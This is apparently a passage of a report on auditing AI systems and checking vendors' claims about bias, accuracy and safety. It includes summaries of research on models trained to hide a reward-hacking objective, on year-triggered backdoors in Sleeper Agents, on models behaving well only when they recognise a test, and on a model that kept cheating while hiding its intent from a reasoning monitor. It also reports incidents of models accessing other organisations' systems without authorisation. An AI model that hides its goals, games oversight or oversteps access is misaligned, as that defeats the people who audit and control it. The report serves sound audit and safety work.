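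An auditor who examines only the public product may also miss incidents. Those that Mascellino lists happened while companies were testing their models, and an auditor with a customer's account would not have seen them. To learn about such incidents, an auditor needs internal records, such as logs, earlier test results, incident reports and staff messages. These records also show whether the company acted on a warning. However, the company produced them, and if its monitor missed an attempt, the list of incidents will not include it. The auditor should therefore examine a random sample of the raw logs as well as the alerts.

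An auditor with access to the model itself can test it without the filters that surround the public version, and can also retrain a copy. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could do so. Training the copy to stop refusing would help the auditor find out. The auditor could also look for warning signs in the model's activations.

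A 2025 experiment compared some of these kinds of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give answers that the scoring software would rate highly, even where those ratings were wrong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it requests, failed.

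The result suggests that skilled people can miss a serious problem if they see only outputs. But a single failure by one team is weak evidence. The successful teams also had both the training data and the parameters, and the training data may have helped them more.

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to a model, since a stolen copy could be worth billions and its safeguards would be easy to remove. An auditor can address most of these concerns by working on the company's premises and computers. Brundage and colleagues thought that audits able to rule out deception by the company were not yet feasible, so nobody should expect the first audits under the accord to do so. The audit reports should disclose what access the auditor had.

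### Who checks the auditors

Many industries solve the problem of unqualified auditors through accreditation, in which another organisation checks that an auditor is competent and impartial. This differs from certification, in which the auditor examines a company.

The most developed scheme of this kind for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible for it, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and chooses controls. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. A certifier reviews the documents and visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns every year.

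National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers. They apply a general standard for certifiers of management systems, which forbids a certifier from advising a client on the system it will certify. In July 2025 ISO added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets further requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know. These rules cover several points that the accord leaves open. Unaccredited firms can still issue certificates, so a buyer should check that the certifier is accredited for ISO 42001 in particular.

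A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI and that a certifier found it in use, but not that any model is accurate, fair or safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, and certifiers do not have to test models. A company could in principle sell hiring software with an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep its certificate, if it had assessed the risk, recorded its reasons for accepting it and followed its own procedures. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products.

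After Schellman had certified Anthropic, it came to light that Anthropic's models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The incidents do not prove that the certificate was wrong, because a well-managed company can have accidents, and a good management system should encourage disclosing them. But a customer who had taken the certificate as a statement about how Claude behaves would have misunderstood it.

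### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to show, before selling them, that they meet legal requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. This procedure is called conformity assessment. Developers often do it themselves, although the name suggests an outside audit.

Software that scores job applicants or scores people for credit is high-risk under the Act. The developer assesses itself through a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. If the bank in the first section bought its two systems in Europe, each could come with a declaration of conformity that only the seller had checked. The declaration would still matter because the seller would be legally responsible for it, but the bank should not mistake it for third-party assurance.

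Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices. A developer of biometric software can avoid outside assessment if it fully applies recognised standards. National authorities appoint the notified bodies and check their competence and independence.

A notified body examines the developer's documents and can see the training and test data. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. The auditors the six companies are hiring have only the access their contracts provide.

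These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. A vendor that advertises its conformity in 2026 is therefore either complying before the duties apply or referring to something else.

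The models behind chatbots fall under a different part of the Act, which doesn't use notified bodies. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate and reduce serious risks themselves. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the code's safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Four of the six signatories to the US commitments had therefore already promised European regulators some outside evaluation.

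### The UK's roadmap

The British government has moved more slowly. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, it considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It judged the market too young for accreditation because an accreditation body needs agreed standards to check firms against. It thought a professional register or certificate for individuals was more promising.

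As first steps, it planned a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need and set out what information companies should share with them. It also promised £11 million for research into better methods.

It makes sense to agree on what a good audit involves before accrediting firms, because accrediting them first could give poor methods official approval. But until the register exists, British buyers have no simple way to tell competent assurers from incompetent ones, and the 524 companies in the market can keep describing themselves as they like.

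### Tools that governments recommend

Official approval is not a reliable substitute for evidence, as the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, argued in December 2023. For *Risky Analysis*, Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon reviewed 18 "AI governance tools" that governments and international organisations had published or promoted. The tools included guidance, questionnaires, technical frameworks and software, and most were not products. Kaye and Dixon compared the tools' methods with published research on whether those methods work.

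The review found that seven of the 18 tools (39%) included or recommended faulty methods. The main examples were SHAP and LIME, used to explain AI decisions, and the four-fifths rule, which some tools had taken from American employment law and applied to unrelated problems in other countries.

Kaye and Dixon's review of 18 AI governance tools is the source of the British government's statement that as many as 38% of such tools may use harmful metrics. The review supports a narrower claim, because Kaye and Dixon did not choose the tools at random, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 64%. They also examined what the tools contained, not whether using them had harmed anyone. Treating SHAP and LIME alike is too simple, since the better SHAP tools clearly beat LIME on complex models in the FinRegLab study.

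The more lasting finding is that official bodies had passed along methods without checking whether they suited the purpose. The World Privacy Forum does not appear to have repeated its count, so it is unclear whether the share has fallen. The OECD still publishes a catalogue of tools without vetting or endorsing them, and says so. But a vendor can advertise that the OECD lists its product, and a buyer who has not read the disclaimer may mistake the listing for approval.

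### What behavioural tests cannot settle

Better auditors would not settle the dispute over what kind of evidence can support a safety claim. Most tests of AI models are behavioural, meaning the tester puts a model in a situation and observes what it does. Some researchers argue that no number of such tests can verify certain claims.

A tester can try only some situations, but claims such as "this model will not sabotage its developer's work" also cover situations that a tester can't safely create, such as one in which the sabotage could really succeed. A safe model and a dangerous one might behave identically in every test and differently in those situations. If so, the test results cannot show which one the auditor has.

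In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have passed the model. The experiment shows that ordinary tests could miss such a fault, but not that models develop one by themselves, because the researchers put it there deliberately.

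The problem gets worse if a model can tell that someone is testing it. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.03%. But suppose the model recognises 99 out of every 100 tests and behaves well in those regardless. Only the remaining 100 tests, which the auditor would usually not be able to identify, show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the upper limit rises to 3%.

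If behavioural evidence is not enough, the natural remedy is to look inside the model. Anthropic researchers did this with the sleeper agents and found that simple probes of the activations could detect when the model was about to insert a security hole. A requirement based on this approach would make developers show that a model's internal workings, as well as its answers, are free of warning signs.

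Other researchers agree that internal evidence is useful but don't think it should decide whether a model passes. One reason is that the methods are unreliable, as the tests of sparse autoencoders showed, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have looked for the wrong sign. The probes for sleeper agents worked on faults that researchers had planted, and faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect.

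The other reason is that a developer required to pass a test of its models' internals may train the models until they pass, which could remove the warning sign without removing the danger. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a similar result. The researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on a task. The model learned to stop writing about cheating but went on cheating. The experiment involved written reasoning, not activations, but training against a probe would carry the same risk.

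The objections are convincing against using probes to pass a model, but much less so against using them to fail one. If a probe shows a model preparing to deceive its users, an auditor has good reason to investigate further, even though finding no such sign proves little. Auditors should therefore keep some of their probes secret from the developer's training team and use the results to choose new behavioural tests.

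The auditors under the accord can also avoid part of the dispute, because the September text asks them to assess controls, not certify a model's intentions. An auditor can instruct a model to attempt a break-in and record whether the monitor detects it, without knowing whether the model would attempt one by itself. Staged attacks may be easier to catch than real ones, so the auditor should hire skilled people to design them and report how they were made. Another auditor could then check a claim such as "the monitor caught 190 of 200 attacks of these kinds." A company that gets this result should not advertise it as "the model is safe," which another auditor could not check.

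## What the cases share and how to test a claim

Most of the vendors that critics or regulators have accused of overclaiming had some evidence, but it supported a narrower claim than the one they advertised.

| Case and claim | What someone had tested | Who paid for the test | How the gap came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors of credit explainability tools: the explanations are accurate | Seven companies' products, on the same models | JPMorgan Chase and two other funders | An independent study, under code names | None for any named vendor |
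| Andreessen Horowitz: recent advances "resolved" the black-box problem | It cited no test | Nobody | Researchers contradicted it | None, and no known correction |
| Goodfire: training halved a model's hallucinations | One small model with a monitor attached | Goodfire | Goodfire's own paper | None |
| HireVue: its assessments "work as advertised" on bias | Pre-built assessments for early-career candidates | HireVue | Critics read the auditor's report | Bad publicity |
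| Some vendors and auditors in New York City: tools passed, or have no bias | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Vendors or employers | Researchers collected 116 audits | No known penalty |
| IntelliVision: "zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates, in government tests | The US government | FTC investigation | Consent order, no payment |
| Aon: "bias-free" hiring tests | Average scores by race, among other things | Aon | ACLU complaint, still unproven | No public action |
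| Workado: 98.3% accuracy | Research abstracts | Nobody (students did it for a thesis) | FTC investigation | Consent order, no payment |
| Pieces: under one serious error in 100,000 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Texas investigation, whose findings Pieces denies | Settlement, no penalty |
| accessiBe: makes any website compliant | Nothing adequate, the FTC alleged | Undisclosed | FTC investigation | Consent order, $1 million |
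| Delve: compliance within days | Disputed | Delve's clients | An anonymous client and a leak | Lost customers and a lawsuit, but no official finding |

These cases do not show how common overclaiming is. They came to light because a regulator investigated, a critic read a report or somebody leaked documents, and these things are less likely to happen to a vendor whose claims are modest and true. Such vendors exist; for example, pymetrics's auditors largely confirmed what the company had said about the four-fifths rule.

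### Recurring gaps

The most common problem is a general claim based on a narrow test. Workado used a test result for research abstracts to sell a detector for marketing copy, and HireVue let a finding about some of its assessments sound like a finding about all of them. Vendors also present measurements as overall judgments, as Whippy did when it used a score on matched profiles to claim "unbiased hiring".

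Sometimes the test data doesn't resemble real use. At least one New York audit used random scores. Other auditors ignored missing data, and one passed a tool despite lacking demographic information for most applicants. In several of the cases, including HireVue's, the company also paid for its own examination.

These faults can also make a product look worse than it is. A test at the median can overstate a disparity, for example, and the applicants missing from an audit may have done well. But vendors choose which results to advertise, so the errors in advertised results tend to favour the vendor.

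### False claims, bad publicity and early results

More testing could not have supported Andreessen Horowitz's claim about the black-box problem, and the firm should have corrected it. HireVue's auditor, by contrast, was mostly candid about the limits of its work. The fault lay mainly in the publicity, and buyers would have been worse off if HireVue had kept the report secret.

Goodfire's reduction in hallucinations was real, and the company published it in detail, but it came from one laboratory working on one model. The result may well hold for other models. A customer who needs the same result on another model should make the purchase conditional on a trial.

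The facts about Delve and Pieces are still in dispute. A buyer should treat their claims as unverified, not as false.

Careful buyers could have found several of the gaps. Goodfire's paper and the government's tests of IntelliVision were public, and anyone with a screen reader could try accessiBe's product. But Workado's customers had no obvious way to discover that its detector came from a student thesis. Buyers therefore need to demand evidence from vendors and run their own tests, as well as read what is public.

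### A procedure for buyers

1. Write the claim as a statement that could turn out to be false. No test can refute "fair", but a test can refute "every racial group advances at 0.8 times the highest group's rate or more". If the vendor won't agree to any such statement, it has not promised anything a buyer can check.
2. Obtain the full report, including the disclaimers, and preferably from the auditor. A badge or dashboard is not enough.
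3. Match the version and the population. The auditor should have tested the product now on sale, on people like the buyer's applicants or customers, at the cutoff the buyer will use.
4. Check the arithmetic and the missing data. Recalculate the main figures from the raw counts, and work out how far the excluded people could change them.
5. Ask who could have stopped publication. If the vendor could, ask how many audits it has commissioned and request all of them.
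6. Run a small test on your own data, and decide beforehand what result would count as a failure.
7. Put the claim in the contract, in the words from step 1, with a method of measurement and a remedy.

The early steps are the cheapest, since they need little more than a document and a calculator. Many bad claims will fail there.

The fifth step guards against selective publication. Suppose a mediocre tool has a 30% chance of passing any one audit. A vendor that commissions four independent audits and publishes only the best has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting a pass to advertise.

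### The procedure applied to an invented audit

Suppose a vendor offers the bank from the first section a hiring tool advertised as "Independently audited. No racial bias. Every impact ratio above 0.85." The bank and the vendor agree that this means every racial group meets the four-fifths rule. The full report contains the counts below, and the bank adds the last column.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Ratio in the report | Ratio to the highest rate |
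|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 1,000 | 550 | 55% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 1,500 | 660 | 44% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Black | 1,500 | 645 | 43% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Unknown | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | Left out | Left out |

The auditor tested version 3 on applicants for shop jobs at six retailers, which advanced nearly half of them. The vendor now sells version 4, and the bank advances only one in ten applicants for its analyst jobs. Even a perfect audit of version 3 would therefore be weak evidence of how the tool will work at the bank.

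The ratio of 1.10 indicates an arithmetic error. The auditor divided every rate by the white rate, although Asian applicants had the highest rate. Dividing by the Asian rate lowers the ratio for Black applicants from 0.86 to 0.78, just below four-fifths.

The 2,000 applicants of unknown race advanced less often than any known group. If they had the same racial mix as the other applicants, and each racial group among them advanced at a rate of 30%, the overall Black selection rate would be 40.4% and the Asian rate 50%, a ratio of 0.81. If half of them were Black and none were Asian, the ratio would be 0.69. The true ratio could therefore be above or below 0.8, depending on the race of these applicants.

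When the bank asks whether the vendor could have withheld the report, the vendor admits that it could have. It also mentions an earlier audit of version 2, which it declines to share. That audit may have found nothing serious, but the bank can no longer assume that the report it has seen is typical.

The bank then runs version 4 on last year's 1,200 analyst applicants, whose race it already knows, and looks at the 120 highest scorers. They include 72 of the 600 white applicants (12%, the highest rate of any group) and 16 of the 200 Black applicants (8%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.67. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in eight with groups of this size. With four times as many applicants, it would arise less than once in 500 trials, so the bank should ask for a larger test before signing.

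| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| An auditor compared selection rates by race | Yes |
| Version 3 met the four-fifths rule for every group | No. It narrowly failed on the published counts, and the missing data leaves the true result uncertain |
| Version 4 will meet the rule at the bank | Unknown, and the bank's trial gives some reason for doubt |
| The tool has no racial bias | No |
| The tool discriminates unlawfully | The evidence doesn't establish this either |

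The bank might still buy the tool. It should calculate the same ratio for last year's manual screening, because a tool with a ratio of 0.67 would improve on human screeners with a ratio of 0.5.

If the bank does buy the tool, the vendor could promise in the contract a ratio of at least 0.8 at the bank's own cutoff, measured on enough applicants that chance is unlikely to decide the result. The vendor would have to announce new versions in advance and give a refund if the tool fell short. The contract should also forbid the vendor to reach 0.8 by adjusting scores by race, which US employment law prohibits. How the ratio is measured matters as much as the number. Pieces said it guaranteed its error rate by contract, but such a guarantee depends on who counts the errors and which ones they classify as severe.

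A shop with 20 applicants a year can't run a useful trial of its own. It has to rely on someone else's audit, so it matters a great deal whether auditors give more favorable results to those who pay them.

### What happens when the client pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where the law requires highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The rules were strict on paper, since the regulator certified audit teams, limited each to 15 plants a year and could strike off any that filed false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

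Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing arrangement. Under this arrangement, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked 20% of the readings during unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned more.

At plants under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for soot and dust were within the legal limit. When the engineers rechecked, they found 59% above the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

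The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from better auditors.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecks alone, for instance, would do little if plants could still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The study also shows why a cheap audit should worry a buyer. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements.

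AI audits would be easier to recheck than factory audits in one way, because a second auditor can rerun the same test on the same data, while a factory's emissions change daily. However, Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit to measure against, and most claims about AI have no such limit. The six companies in the White House accord will choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did.

Credit ratings show a subtler version of the problem. Companies pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay their debts, and some loans charge the borrower more interest if its rating falls. A downgrade then costs the agency's own client money. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more. The effect was stronger for the most profitable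 clients. It did not weaken after the two largest agencies settled with the US government over inflated ratings and renewed their commitment to quality.

The banks that made these loans seemed to know about the bias, because they charged higher interest where the bias was likely to be worse. Investors who later bought the loans did not demand the same compensation. In the market for bias audits, a large bank with its own analysts may likewise discount a flattering report that a small employer believes.

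Selling other services to a client also seems to affect ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them than agencies without such business gave those companies. Those companies also defaulted more often. A buyer should therefore ask what else the auditor sells to the vendor.

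Having investors, who use credit ratings, pay for them has not clearly worked better than having the rated companies pay. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies paid by the companies they rate. Of those three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make low-rated ones costly to hold, so they benefit from generous ratings, as the rated companies do.

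Employers who buy hiring software may be in the same position, because many want a certificate to keep on file. Making them pay for audits would not help much if they also want the software to pass. A better payer would be someone who loses money when the auditor is too lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers for this reason, though they recommend more research before anyone settles on a payment model.

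The evidence from financial audits is mixed. South Korea's regulator has at times chosen the auditors of certain companies. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no improvement in several measures, including how many hours auditors worked and how often they qualified their opinions. In 2019 Korea introduced a broader scheme, under which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that this scheme was associated with better financial reporting. Neither study assigned auditors at random, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they suggest that having a regulator choose the auditor does not guarantee quality.

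Such reforms also cost money. Ji reports in *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* that the average audit fee for a listed Korean company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. Companies called this excessive. Accountants replied that they were working longer hours and that the hourly fee in 2020 was slightly lower than in 2010. If so, the earlier, lower fees had bought fewer hours of auditing.

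Auditors can also favour a client without meaning to. In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy), the legal scholars Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese describe experiments in which auditors favoured a side after only imagining that it was their client. Having to explain their reasoning to a panel made the bias worse. A signed declaration of independence is unlikely to prevent this bias.

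Giles and Coglianese also examined 95 carbon-offset projects that had seriously overstated their benefits, and found that about two-thirds of the current auditors for one registry, Verra, had approved at least one. Verra objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that Giles and Coglianese had picked these projects, out of 2,485, because they were known to be bad. Giles and Coglianese say the sample is not representative and use it only to show that the failures were not confined to one or two auditors. The two-thirds figure is also less damning than it sounds, because if bad projects were spread evenly, an auditor that had checked 50 projects would have about an 86% chance of having approved at least one bad one.

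### What regulators can do

Regulators can demand evidence for advertising claims, as the FTC does. This needs no new law and covers claims about every kind of product, including claims that no audit rule anticipated. But the FTC usually acts after customers have paid, and its orders against IntelliVision and Workado do not entitle customers to see the evidence.

A public register of audits would give buyers that evidence. It would work best if vendors had to register an audit before it began, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, because an audit with no published result would then be easy to notice. A register would have revealed the missing audit of version 2 in the bank's example. It would not catch companies that never commission an audit, which is a large problem in New York.

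Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does not remove the incentive to please the client. The auditors who misreported pollution in Gujarat all had certificates from the regulator. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine accreditation with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw it. This body would be modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

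A government can also test products itself, as NIST does with face recognition, so that vendors can't choose an easy test. This works well for products that all do the same job, but less well for hiring software, because an employer's cutoff and applicants affect the result. Publishing the results is not enough to prevent overclaiming, as IntelliVision's advertising showed.

Making auditors liable for bad work has had the most unpredictable effects. In 2010 a US law, the Dodd-Frank Act, exposed rating agencies to the same liability as other experts whose opinions appear in documents for investors. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers name them. Rules for bonds backed by loans required the documents to include ratings, so that market faced a shutdown. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), let issuers leave the ratings out. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform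 was still asking the SEC to withdraw that exemption in 2022 (*Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*).

The same law increased agencies' liability more generally. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) found that agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings afterward. The odds of a false warning (a "junk" rating for a bond that did not default within a year) rose by 84%. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered bond prices by an average of 1.02% before the law and 0.65% after it. The economic recovery may explain some of the false warnings, but the effects were strongest in industries where the agencies had the most reputation to protect. An AI auditor afraid of lawsuits might similarly fail good products or write reports too cautious to be useful.

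Holding certifiers liable can help victims even when the vendor has gone out of business. A French manufacturer of unsafe breast implants had gone into liquidation by the time a court found its German certifier negligent. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that about 2,700 women were due compensation, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), the certifier's own account, stresses that the court dismissed many other claims. For AI audits, a sensible rule would make auditors liable for reporting tests they did not perform, or performed carelessly, but not for every product that later fails.

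A regulator with a small budget should probably start with a register of audits and recheck a random sample of them. Gujarat's results suggest that this would work better if someone other than the vendor also chose the auditor, but rechecking could begin before politicians agree on who should pay.

### Would strict demands discourage honest vendors?

Vendors can object that scrutiny punishes openness. HireVue published a limited audit and attracted years of criticism, while competitors that published nothing attracted much less. Critics of Goodfire's announcement can find most of their evidence in Goodfire's own paper. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash against companies that report safety incidents could encourage them to hide information. If buyers and regulators reject anything short of a complete audit, a small company with a modest but honest test may keep it private.

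This is a serious objection to requiring every vendor to have a large audit, but a much weaker one to requiring claims to match the evidence. A company that has checked 300 randomly chosen summaries and found no severe errors can report that result and add that the true rate is probably below 1%. That statement is less impressive than "one in 100,000", but it is accurate, useful to a hospital and needs only a small audit to support it. HireVue's critics objected mainly to how it described its audit, so an accurate press release would have answered most of their complaints.

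Lax standards also discourage honest vendors. A company that pays for a careful test and reports a ratio of 0.83 looks worse than a competitor that tests nothing and advertises "no bias". In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor similarly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. He has an interest in saying so, but Gujarat's audit prices support his argument.

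If publication is voluntary, some vendors will still withhold poor results. Regulators could reduce the temptation by giving a company time to fix a problem that it finds and publishes itself before imposing a penalty. They should not extend that protection to advertising that contradicts the published result. Buyers can help by asking every bidder for results from the same test, so that a vendor with an imperfect result isn't competing against vendors that disclose nothing.
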